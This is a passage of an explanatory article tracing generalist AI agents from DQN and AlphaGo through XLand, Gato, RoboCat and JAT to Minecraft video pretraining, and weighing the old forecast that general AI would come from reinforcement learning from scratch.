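# Generalist agents built on foundation models, from Gato to SIMA and Genie

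## What was the older forecast, and what would count as its coming true?

A generalist agent is an AI system that carries out many kinds of task with one neural network, choosing its actions step by step in response to what it observes. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built several well-known examples. Gato (2022) played Atari games, captioned images and moved a robot arm, and the SIMA agents (2024 and 2025) follow instructions in 3D video games. The related Genie models (2024 to 2026) generate worlds that a person or an agent can move around in. The 2025 SIMA agent is built on a foundation model, a large network trained on large amounts of text, images or video and adaptable to many uses.

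The research behind these systems began with a plan to train agents that started with no knowledge and learned from reward in games and simulations. For much of the 2010s, many researchers, above all at DeepMind and OpenAI, expected the first general AI to be such an agent. This forecast is scattered across papers, launch announcements and lecture slides, and checking it against what happened means first separating what people predicted from what they assumed.

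### One game, two ways of training

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and earns points for each brick broken. When a computer program plays, the program is the agent and the game is its environment. At each step the agent observes the screen, chooses an action (a joystick movement) and receives a reward, a number that here equals the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule, in this case a neural network, that turns what it has observed into its next action. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the agent by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely.

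Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this set-up famous with the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its network starts with random weights, so at first the paddle moves aimlessly. The input is the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each available action, the network estimates the total future reward that would follow. The agent takes either the action with the highest estimate or, to keep exploring, a random one; the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The program stores the agent's recent experience and trains the network on random samples of it. Each update moves an old estimate towards the reward received plus the network's highest estimate for the next screen. Repeated updates spread credit for a broken brick back to the paddle movement that sent the ball there.

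Written as a formula, RL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. The expectation is an average over the games the policy would produce, because both the game and the policy may involve chance.

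One could also train a Breakout player without using the score. Record an expert's games, then train a network to predict, for each screen, which way the expert moved the joystick. That is imitation learning. Pretraining applies the same idea of prediction to far larger stores of data, and does so before anyone has a particular use in mind. A language model, for example, reads text as a sequence of tokens (units such as word pieces) $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

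$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}\right)$$

The sum is small when the model gave high probability to each token that actually came next. If some tokens stand for button presses, the same formula covers imitation learning. A developer can then fine-tune the pretrained network, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset such as recorded Breakout games.

Next-token training and RL differ in where the learning signal comes from. In next-token training, the data contain the right answer at every position, and the network's predictions don't change the data. In RL, the agent receives only a numerical reward, sometimes thousands of steps after the action that earned it, and its actions affect what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that estimates moving left is best and then gets most of its training data from the left-hand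 side. A network that perfectly predicts an expert's moves reproduces the expert's play, mistakes included, whereas a policy that maximises score may find a way of playing that no person has shown it.

### What the game-playing agents achieved

The early results made large hopes reasonable. Mnih and colleagues tried DQN on seven Atari games, where it beat earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. Two years later, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported results on 49 games. DQN beat previous machine-learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half, using the same network design and settings throughout. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. Kumaran and Hassabis pointed out that a person new to Breakout already knows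 how balls bounce, whereas they had asked how an agent could learn the game "totally from scratch", with only the pixels, the controls and the score.

DQN did no better than random play on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make many correct moves before scoring any points. Researchers improved on such weak results over the following years, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

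Agents also succeeded at harder games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the champion programs in all three. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of top professionals at StarCraft II, a strategy game, and OpenAI Five did the same at Dota 2, a team game. Both games are fast and hide information from the players. AlphaStar does not fit the ideal of learning from scratch, though, because DeepMind trained it to imitate recorded human games before using RL.

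Skill at one game did little to help these systems with another. "General" described the learning method, which worked on many games, and rarely the trained agent. For the Atari results, DeepMind trained a separate DQN agent on each game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero and the RL systems that succeeded at StarCraft II and Dota 2 also had to repeat their training from the beginning for each new game. The agents could cope with new maps and opponents, but a change of goal could lead to "catastrophic failure", according to Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*.

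### Who expected general AI from this

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, described the programme in an article on DeepMind's site, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, 2016). The goal was to build artificial agents with the performance and generality of humans. They would learn by trial and error, "solely from rewards or punishments", and build their own knowledge from raw inputs such as vision, without hand-made features. Silver's slides for a conference tutorial that year, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sum this up as an equation in which reinforcement learning plus deep learning equals general intelligence, and describe the target as "a single agent which can solve any human-level task". Both sources state a research goal and express confidence in a method, but neither gives a date or a probability.

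OpenAI's version came in two releases in 2016. The first was Gym, a software toolkit that gave many environments a common interface, so researchers could test one algorithm on all of them. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) write that "the tasks are meant to be solved from scratch". This describes how people ran experiments at the time and is not a prediction. It appears in a list of future plans, beside a proposal to let algorithms train on one task after another. The convention mattered because Gym became the field's de facto standard interface, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on its successor.

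OpenAI announced the second release, *Universe* (2016), with a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and the video game GTA V. An agent would operate them all through screen pixels, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's stated goal was a single agent that could use its experience in some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it wrote "would be a major step towards general intelligence". In his newsletter that day, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, wrote that the contest in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computation (Clark 2016, *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting*).

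OpenAI's Universe announcement, the most enthusiastic statement of the plan, criticized training agents from scratch and left room for human data. OpenAI said that agents began each task by acting at random through tens of millions of trials. It proposed giving them experience of many other tasks first, so their knowledge would still come from environments. It also reported that imitating human demonstrations was "extremely useful" for giving agents a sensible policy before RL began, and that imitation worked on some browser tasks where RL had struggled to explore.

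Silver, Singh and colleagues made the fullest theoretical case five years later, in *Reward is enough* (2021). They argued that a rich enough environment forces a reward-maximising agent to develop the abilities people associate with intelligence. In their example, an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps build a company. They conjectured that powerful RL agents in complex environments would in practice become intelligent in this way, and that if so, RL offers "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence. They did not claim that it would be the first or fastest route, and they gave no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take. They allowed that some knowledge may be innate, as it must be for a newborn gazelle that has to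 run from a lion, but they expected most knowledge in a rich world to come from learning.

Later in 2021, Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind made the most direct attempt to build what the forecast described. They created XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the rules of each game. A goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere", using "and" and "or". At each step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its goal is met and 0 otherwise. RL on a fixed set of tasks did not succeed, so the team had the training program keep choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. They also trained agents in generations, each of which began by copying the behaviour of the previous one. They used no human gameplay data. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps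 across 3.4 million different tasks.

The team then tested the agents on games they had not trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents scored some reward in every test task that a human could solve. This is a low standard, since a single rewarded step meets it, and all the games shared the same controls, physics and small set of shapes and colours. After about 30 minutes of extra training, XLand agents also improved greatly on new tasks that agents with no earlier training often could not learn at all. This result bears on what "from scratch" should mean, because earlier training helped a great deal, but that training consisted of playing other games for reward.

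### Dissent, and how common the view was

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, ranked the methods in the opposite order in a talk at the NIPS conference in 2016. He said, as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) is the bulk of it, supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is the icing, and RL is the cherry. His reason was the amount of information in the training signal. In his slides, LeCun (2017) estimated that pure RL gives a machine a few bits for some samples, while predicting the next frames of a video gives it millions of bits per sample, though unreliable ones. He added that he wasn't criticizing RL, which his own laboratory also worked on.

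Silver and colleagues later argued that prediction may help an agent understand its experience but contains no principle for choosing actions, and that an agent learning from a fixed dataset can only solve problems already largely solved in the data. They also allowed an agent to use signals besides reward, including predictions of its own observations, to speed up its learning. Their position is closer to LeCun's than the slogans suggest, because he was talking about where most of the information comes from and they were talking about what makes behaviour serve a goal. They disagree about whether reward could drive nearly all of an agent's learning in a rich enough world.

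It is harder to establish how many people shared the RL view. Almost all the statements from the time come from DeepMind and OpenAI, and companies announcing their own work have reason to present it as a step towards something large. The evidence for the wider mood is recollections. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, says in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that RL on games was the "zeitgeist" and that for a few years "everyone" was doing it. He now calls the period a misstep, and says he had doubts about games at the time, which suggests that opinion was not unanimous even inside OpenAI. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* likewise describes turning the digital world into RL environments as OpenAI's initial plan, which Yao later thought was missing prior knowledge. Both men were looking back after language models had succeeded, and hindsight can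 make an earlier consensus seem stronger than it was. There is firmer evidence about how researchers trained agents. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind write in *SIMA 2* (2025) that early deep-learning agents with bodies, real or simulated, were mostly trained from scratch and mostly failed to generalise beyond their training settings. But this does not show that the researchers expected general AI to arrive that way.

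### Four claims and their tests

None of these documents contains the whole forecast. Silver's 2016 article includes the agent, the reward and the raw inputs, and Universe adds the games. XLand comes nearest to joining all the parts, but its makers claimed only that it was a step towards more general agents. The older forecast is therefore a composite, and it is fairer to test its parts separately. "General AI" here means general intelligence as Silver and colleagues define it, the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts.

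| Claim about the first general AI | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It will be an agent | Its generality shows in long tasks where it acts, observes the result and adjusts | It is general as a predictor or answerer of questions, and acting adds little |
| It will learn chiefly from reward | Most of its abilities come from reward-based training and vanish without it | Most of its abilities are present before any reward-based training |
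| It will start from scratch | Its training begins from random weights and uses no human text, images or recordings | It depends on such data, and comparable systems without them fall well short |
| It will train in games and simulations | Most of the experience from which it learns to act comes from games or simulated worlds | It learns to act mainly from human records or from work in real settings |

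Each test can be read so loosely that the claim could hardly fail. *Reward is enough* formally defines an agent as anything that receives observations and outputs actions, so a chatbot taking turns in a conversation would qualify. The claim is meaningful only if it is about agents that pursue goals over many steps, in settings that change in response to their actions.

"Chiefly" is the hardest word to define. It could refer to the share of computing power that goes to reward-based training, the amount of information that training supplies, or the abilities lost when developers leave it out, and these measures may disagree. For example, a short stage of RL might use little computing power and still enable a model to finish a task it otherwise could not. The third measure is the most informative because it concerns what the agent can do, but it requires experiments that remove one stage of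 training and keep the rest.

The claim about starting from scratch concerns where an agent's knowledge comes from. An agent that brings skills from a thousand earlier games to a new one still counts as starting from scratch, provided that it learned those skills from reward and its initial weights were random. This is how OpenAI and the XLand team hoped to achieve transfer. An agent pretrained on human text does not count. Some human knowledge gets in regardless, through the design of the simulator and the choice of what to reward, and AlphaZero was given the rules of its games. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, so their position is weaker than this claim, and the claim's failure would not by itself refute it.

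Whether the last claim comes true depends on what counts as a simulation. DeepMind's examples were mostly games and simulated physical worlds. Universe also included web pages and office-style applications, so by that precedent a practice environment for programming or web browsing would count. The claim is much more likely to fail if only games and physical worlds count, so a fair score has to give a result for both the narrow and the broad reading.

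Nobody attached a date or a probability to the forecast, so forecasters cannot score it numerically as they do election predictions. People also disagree about whether any existing system is already general AI. The tests can still apply to the most general systems available, with the result open to revision. Some of the forecast's claims could also prove true while others prove false. For example, a pretrained network that then learned from reward in a simulated world would fit the claims about agents and simulations but not the one about starting from scratch, and experiments would have to settle the one about reward.

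## How did Gato perform 604 tasks with one network, and what did it show?

DeepMind's XLand agents played millions of different games, but always in the same kind of simulated world and with the same controls. Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, handles games, images, conversation and a real robot arm with one fixed set of weights. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single agent could learn a large number of tasks and then adapt to many more with a little extra data. Gato learned hundreds of tasks at once, but it adapted to new ones less consistently.

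### Writing screens, words and joint angles as one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. To use one for control, Reed and colleagues had to turn every kind of observation and action into tokens.

| Kind of data | How it enters the sequence | Token numbers |
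|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order | None: a small network turns each patch directly into a vector |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Written as whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | Sorted into 1,024 bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |

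Button presses share their numbers with some word pieces, so the network has to use the surrounding tokens to tell them apart.

Continuous readings need an extra step because some sensors give values far larger than others. Before binning, a formula known as mu-law encoding squeezes each reading $x$ into the range from −1 to 1:

$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(|x|\mu+1)}{\log(M\mu+1)},\qquad \mu=100,\quad M=256$$

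Suppose a sensor on a robot's joint reads 2.0. Then $F(2)=\log 201/\log 25601\approx 0.5225$. The 1,024 bins divide the range from −1 to 1 equally, so the bin number, counting from zero, is the whole part of $(0.5225+1)\times 512\approx 779.5$, which is 779. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,779. Any reading between about 1.98 and 2.02 gets the same token, whereas near 200 a single bin covers about four units, so the formula distinguishes small readings more finely than large ones. Without it, 1,024 equal bins from −256 to 256 would each be half a unit wide. Gato doesn't apply the formula to actions, because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of its environments.

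For each time step, the sequence contains the observation, then a separator token, then the action. A whole game becomes a long string of such steps, which the transformer processes much as it would a document.

### Predicting actions, then taking them

Gato's training uses the next-token formula of a language model with one addition, a mask $m$:

$$-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p_\theta\left(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}\right)$$

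The mask $m_t$ is 1 if token $x_t$ is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Each training step sums the loss over a batch of 512 sequences. Gato therefore learns to predict which button the recorded player pressed, but is not trained to predict the next screen. For control tasks, this is plain imitation learning. The formula contains no reward, although Reed and colleagues note that such a network could in principle be trained with RL.

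Many tasks look alike at the start, and Gato receives no label identifying the task. For example, two tasks for the same simulated robot arm may have identical observations and controls. Gato's input also includes its own earlier actions, so a few wrong moves can look like evidence that it is doing a different task. Reed and colleagues addressed both problems by prompting. In training, they put part of another episode of the same task before a quarter of the sequences. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, which often shows the goal. In testing, they usually gave Gato the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

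The first observation follows the prompt. The network then produces an action one token at a time, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. Software reverses the tokenization to turn these tokens into a button press or a set of torques. The environment advances one step, and the new observation is added to the sequence. This repeats until the episode ends.

Gato's attention covers only 1,024 tokens, which is very little for tasks with images. The block-stacking robot has two cameras, and each 128-by-128-pixel image takes 64 tokens, one per patch. The window therefore holds fewer than eight steps, or under 0.4 seconds at the robot's 20 steps per second. On the real robot, the team cut the context to a single step to save time, but the network still exceeded its 0.05-second limit by about 0.01 seconds.

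Gato's short context window also limited what it could learn from prompts. Large language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In early tests on new environments, however, Gato did not perform significantly better with a prompt than without one. Demonstrations mainly helped it identify tasks it had already learned.

### Where the skill came from

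Specialist RL agents produced most of Gato's control data. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a separate RL agent for 200 million steps and recorded roughly 20,000 of its episodes. Other RL agents supplied data from simulated robots, mazes and puzzles. But the data for BabyAI, a simple grid world with instruction-following tasks, came from a scripted program with access to hidden information. The agent behind four robot-arm tasks was also an exception, because it had learned from human demonstrations. The team found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert level for the task.

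Control data made up 85.3% of the training samples. The other 14.7% was text and images with captions or questions, mostly from the web. Reed and colleagues call this first stage pretraining because fine-tuning can follow it. Gato used the architecture and training method of a language model, but it started with random weights rather than those of a pretrained model.

Gato thus fell between the older forecast and what came later. Most of its control skills came from specialists trained with rewards, mainly in games and simulations, whose behavior Gato learned to copy. But it was not trained from scratch in the forecast's sense, because a small part of its training data was human text and images.

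Calling Gato a "generalist" means that one set of its weights covers many tasks, unlike the weights of DQN or AlphaZero. It does not mean that Gato could work out an unfamiliar task by itself. For each new game, someone normally had to train a specialist or collect demonstrations first, and Gato could not discover a better strategy itself.

The control tasks in Gato's published data table add up to 596, so the eight text and image datasets probably bring the total to 604. Of the control tasks, 254 are levels of one 3D simulator, DeepMind Lab. Another 110 come from four versions of a single suite of simulated bodies, and 38 are variants of three walking or hopping figures with different limbs removed. These are distinct problems for a controller, but they are much less varied than a reader might expect from the total.

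### How well it did

Gato learned to do most of its control tasks adequately, but generally not as well as the specialist agents whose data it was trained on. Reed and colleagues scored each task on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist's performance. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, about three quarters. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks but 90% on only three.

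Gato found Atari harder, matching or beating the average human score on 23 games, including 11 where it more than doubled that score. The specialists that supplied its data still played better. When the team trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, and on the other seven the specialists had also fallen short of human level. The architecture could therefore learn from nearly all the good data available, and something about sharing the network reduced Gato's total by about 20 games. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. But the Atari-only network trained entirely on Atari, which made up only about a fifth of Gato's training samples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was due to size.

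With the real robot, Gato was about as good as an earlier single-task system at stacking blocks of shapes it had not trained on. Its language was much weaker. Reed and colleagues describe its conversational replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

They also trained networks of three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest is the full Gato. For the same amount of training data, each increase in size clearly improved the average score on the training tasks. This was encouraging, but the trend was based on only three sizes and on tasks included in the training.

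### Did learning one task help with another?

To test adaptation, the team kept all data for four tasks out of training and then fine-tuned on demonstrations of each. They used the 364-million-parameter network because the experiment required training several versions. Before fine-tuning, one version was trained on all the other data, one only on data from the same family of tasks, one only on text and images, and one not at all.

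| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training on text and images alone | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole attached to a cart | No benefit | All the data |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Worse than no earlier training | All the data |
| Collecting coloured apples in the right order in a 3D maze | Some benefit | Data from the same simulator, with nothing visible to gain from the rest |
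| The Atari game Boxing | No benefit | No earlier training |

The version trained on everything did best on only two tasks, neither of which involved images. If broad training gave an agent broadly useful knowledge, that version should have done best on every task. Training on text and images helped only in the 3D maze, perhaps because its scenes look more natural than the other simulations. To explain the Boxing result, Reed and colleagues suggest that the game's screen looked too different from the rest of the data. They cite earlier work which found that Atari games differ so much in visuals, controls and strategy that skill rarely carries over from one to another.

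All of Gato's stacking data showed a robot arm putting a red block on a blue one. The team then had Gato learn to stack blue on green with a real arm and new block shapes. People steered the arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations of the same task, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network that started from random weights and learned from the blue-on-green data succeeded in one of 200 attempts (0.5%).

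Earlier training clearly helped a lot here, but Gato had already seen thousands of episodes of the same kind of robot stacking blocks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Atari or Wikipedia-style text contributed anything. In a further test in simulation, a network trained only on stacking data adapted to new block shapes better than the one trained on everything, which suggests that Atari and text did not help. Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robotics.

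### "The Game is Over!"

A few days after the release, a writer at The Next Web compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that can be played 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, answered on Twitter on 14 May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and better data, and that "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He also wrote that research on memory was needed but philosophy about symbols was not.

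The mention of symbols was a dig at a school of thought whose best-known advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied within days in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. Marcus called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and argued that larger networks were still making the kinds of error that critics had described in 1988. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could produce an astronaut on a horse but had trouble with a red cube on top of a blue cube. Marcus added that success on some problems doesn't guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest, and that AI would have to borrow ideas from the study of human reasoning and language. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind itself, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation.

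Gato's own experiments are a better guide to Gato than Marcus's examples, which come mostly from image and language models. The experiments count against the console comparison, at least in its strong form, because Gato learned some new tasks faster after training on others, while a console doesn't get better at a new game because of the games already stored on it. But they also support Shanahan. An agent that understood "put this block on that one" as a general idea would hardly need 500 demonstrations to swap the colours, and would do better than 60% afterwards, even allowing for the new shapes.

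The two sides were also arguing about different claims. De Freitas used "scale" to cover a long research agenda, including new kinds of memory and data and learning both online and offline. Marcus at first acknowledged this, then mostly attacked the simpler claim that bigger is enough. Later in 2022, Marcus complained that de Freitas had never replied, but granted that bigger models had kept doing more impressive things. Marcus (2025) still argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. AI systems have become far more capable since Gato, but their makers changed the training methods as well as the size, so that progress does not settle which version of the claim was right.

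### RoboCat and an open version

DeepMind's most direct follow-up, *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), narrowed the range of tasks to robot manipulation, with no text or games. It kept Gato's architecture and size, 1.18 billion parameters, but its prompt was a picture of the finished task instead of a demonstration. Besides the next action, the network was trained to predict what the cameras would show five steps later, and this addition improved its performance.

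RoboCat could add to its own training data. People first recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and the team fine-tuned a copy of the network on them. The copy then practised on real robots and produced many more episodes, which went into the training set for the next general version. Failed episodes were still useful, because the last image of any episode can serve as the goal it reached. In a small test, adding the self-generated data to the demonstrations improved performance on all four tasks. People started and stopped the collection, and in each round the network still learned by imitating a fixed dataset.

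On the blue-on-green task, a version of RoboCat with limited training data succeeded 88% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, compared with 60% for Gato. The comparison is a little uneven because Gato had not trained on that set of blocks but did get extra simulated demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, RoboCat's success rate on the real robot was 0%, so it could not do the task just by recombining what it knew either. On the standard stacking benchmark, the two were nearly equal, at 80% for RoboCat and 78% for Gato.

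RoboCat gave better evidence of transfer than Gato. The full version, trained on 240 tasks, outperformed the limited version on the tasks both had trained on, so the additional robot data had helped. It could also learn to control a robot with a three-fingered hand that was absent from its training. Bousmalis and colleagues compared it with strong vision networks trained on large image collections and then on the same kind of robot demonstrations. Those networks did very poorly with up to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task. Training on other robots evidently helped more here than training on general images.

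DeepMind did not release Gato. The closest thing to an independent check is *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024), from a group based mainly at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The group published a similar agent, JAT, with its code, its training data and the specialist agents that generated the data. JAT is more than six times smaller than Gato. It also packs each observation into a single element of the sequence instead of many tokens, so it can look back over 19 times as many steps in Atari as Gato can. Training took about nine days on eight graphics processors of a type that was already several years old.

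JAT beat the average human on 21 Atari games, close to Gato's 23. Relative to specialists, its average Atari score was 31.1% and Gato's was 30.9%. It was somewhat behind Gato on BabyAI (86.2% against 93.2%) and well behind on Meta-World (62.8% against 87.0%). Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution with these figures, because the specialists and some of the tasks differed. Still, the rough agreement makes it likely that Gato's basic result was sound and that one modest transformer can imitate many specialists at once. JAT was a very poor language model, completing "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book."

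Gallouédec and colleagues also tested the decision by Gato's designers to mask out observations. On six tasks, a network that predicted only actions averaged 94.5% of the expert score. Training the network to predict observations too, with a very small weight in the training formula, raised the average to 99.1%, but weighting observations and actions equally made performance worse. Together with RoboCat's result, this suggests that an agent learns to act slightly better if it also learns to predict the results of its actions.

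### Did the gains from scale appear?

Larger networks performed better at the sizes people tried. Gato improved as it grew from 79 million to 1.18 billion parameters. RoboCat's large network beat a 364-million-parameter version by 6 to 21% on simulated building tasks, with the biggest differences on the harder ones. The survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022) reports that larger versions of a transformer trained on many Atari games played better and adapted faster to new games. JAT is a partial exception. It roughly matched Gato's Atari scores at a sixth of the size, which may mean that seeing more of the past can make up for having fewer parameters.

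De Freitas's prediction concerned models far larger than those, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a larger Gato. One obstacle was speed. Reed and colleagues had kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time, and it was already slightly too slow. A shortage of data was probably a bigger obstacle. Developers of language models can collect more text from the web, but Reed and colleagues acknowledged that there was no comparable store of recorded actions. They could generate good data in any simulation once they had a strong agent for it, so each extension of Gato's range first required another specialist agent. They suggested learning from online video instead, though most video comes without a record of which buttons the player pressed.

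Evidence for transfer across very different domains also remained thin. Gallouédec and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work that had demonstrated it, though this slightly understates Gato's result in the 3D maze. More recent agents of another kind show similar limits. In *Gym-V* (2026), RL training on one multi-turn game mostly improved play on that game, while play on others improved little and sometimes got worse. If skills don't carry over, adding tasks to a network only lengthens the list of things it can do, which falls short of the hope behind Gato.

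*Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) reports that, as of February 2025, no later policy had trained on a more diverse set of decision-making tasks than Gato. It explains that training a general policy from random weights takes a great deal of computing power, so researchers had begun to build on models already pretrained on images and text. RT-2, a robot controller from 2023, kept Gato's method of writing actions into the sequence as tokens, but fine-tuned large vision-language models instead of starting from random weights.

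## What does pretraining give an agent that training from scratch does not?

Researchers who build agents on pretrained models hope the agents won't have to learn everything through their own actions. Pretraining can make an agent's first attempts good enough to earn some reward, help it follow instructions that never appeared in its action data, and help it recognise unfamiliar objects. Several teams have measured these gains by training the same network once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. The gains are often large, but they shrink when the pretraining data has little in common with the task.

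### Why random play rarely finds a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. Suppose a game gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, and each choice has ten options. If the agent makes each correct choice with probability $p$, it earns the reward on a given attempt with probability $p^{20}$.

| Chance of making each correct choice | How often an attempt succeeds |
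|---|---|
| 10% (random play) | Once in $10^{20}$ |
| 70% | About once in 1,250 |
| 80% | About once in 87 |
| 90% | About once in 8 |

If a task rewards an agent only after 20 correct choices in a row, and each choice has 10 options with one correct answer, random attempts will almost never succeed. A simulator running a million of them per second would take about three million years, on average, to produce one success. A policy pretrained on human play might make each choice correctly 70% of the time. It would still fail nearly every attempt, but it would succeed about once in 1,250, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to start working. As the policy improves, it has more successes to learn from.

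The problem is much easier if the game rewards each correct choice. A random agent would then need about ten attempts to find each one, or 200 in all. RL researchers often add intermediate rewards for this reason, but they have to know the steps in advance.

Pretraining can also fail if it leaves the agent unprepared for even one step of a task. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices. If the policy has a 70% chance of getting each of 19 choices right but only a one-in-a-million chance of getting the other right, it succeeds about once in 900 million attempts.

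### Minecraft, with and without video pretraining

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), agents play as people do, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. Even collecting a log is hard for an untrained agent with these controls, because it has to attack a tree for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step would manage this once in $2^{60}$ tries, or about once in a billion billion.

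The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed, the same gap that had limited Gato's training data. Baker and colleagues filled it with a second network, an inverse dynamics model. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, then trained the model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out each action from the video. It has an easier job than a policy does, because it can look at what happened afterwards:

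$$\text{inverse dynamics model: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\ldots,o_T) \qquad\qquad \text{policy: } \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\ldots,o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the frame on screen, and $T$ is the end of the clip. If a block breaks in the next frame, the player was probably attacking it. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a 500-million-parameter policy to imitate the players. They estimated that about $2,000 worth of recordings would have been enough for the method to work, though the imitation stage took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

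The resulting policy could chop down trees and sometimes make a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players averaged 5.44.

Baker and colleagues then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. The agents received a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The team used a smaller network here, with 248 million parameters, and trained it over about 1.3 million ten-minute games.

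| Policy at the start of RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Pretrained on all the labelled web video | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but could not smelt the iron |
| The same, then fine-tuned on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent that could not smelt iron resembles the example with one missing step. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained policy was so unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials, that RL had almost no successes to reinforce.

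RL contributed just as clearly. The best imitation-only policy got no further than stone tools, and RL without pretraining didn't reach diamonds either, so getting diamonds required both stages. This complicates the older forecast's claim that general AI will learn chiefly from reward.

The experiment tested only one RL method, with an especially difficult set of controls, so it does not show that learning Minecraft from scratch is impossible in general. It also does not show whether broad knowledge of the world helps, because all the pretraining videos came from Minecraft and showed people doing what the policy later had to do.

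### New instructions and unfamiliar objects

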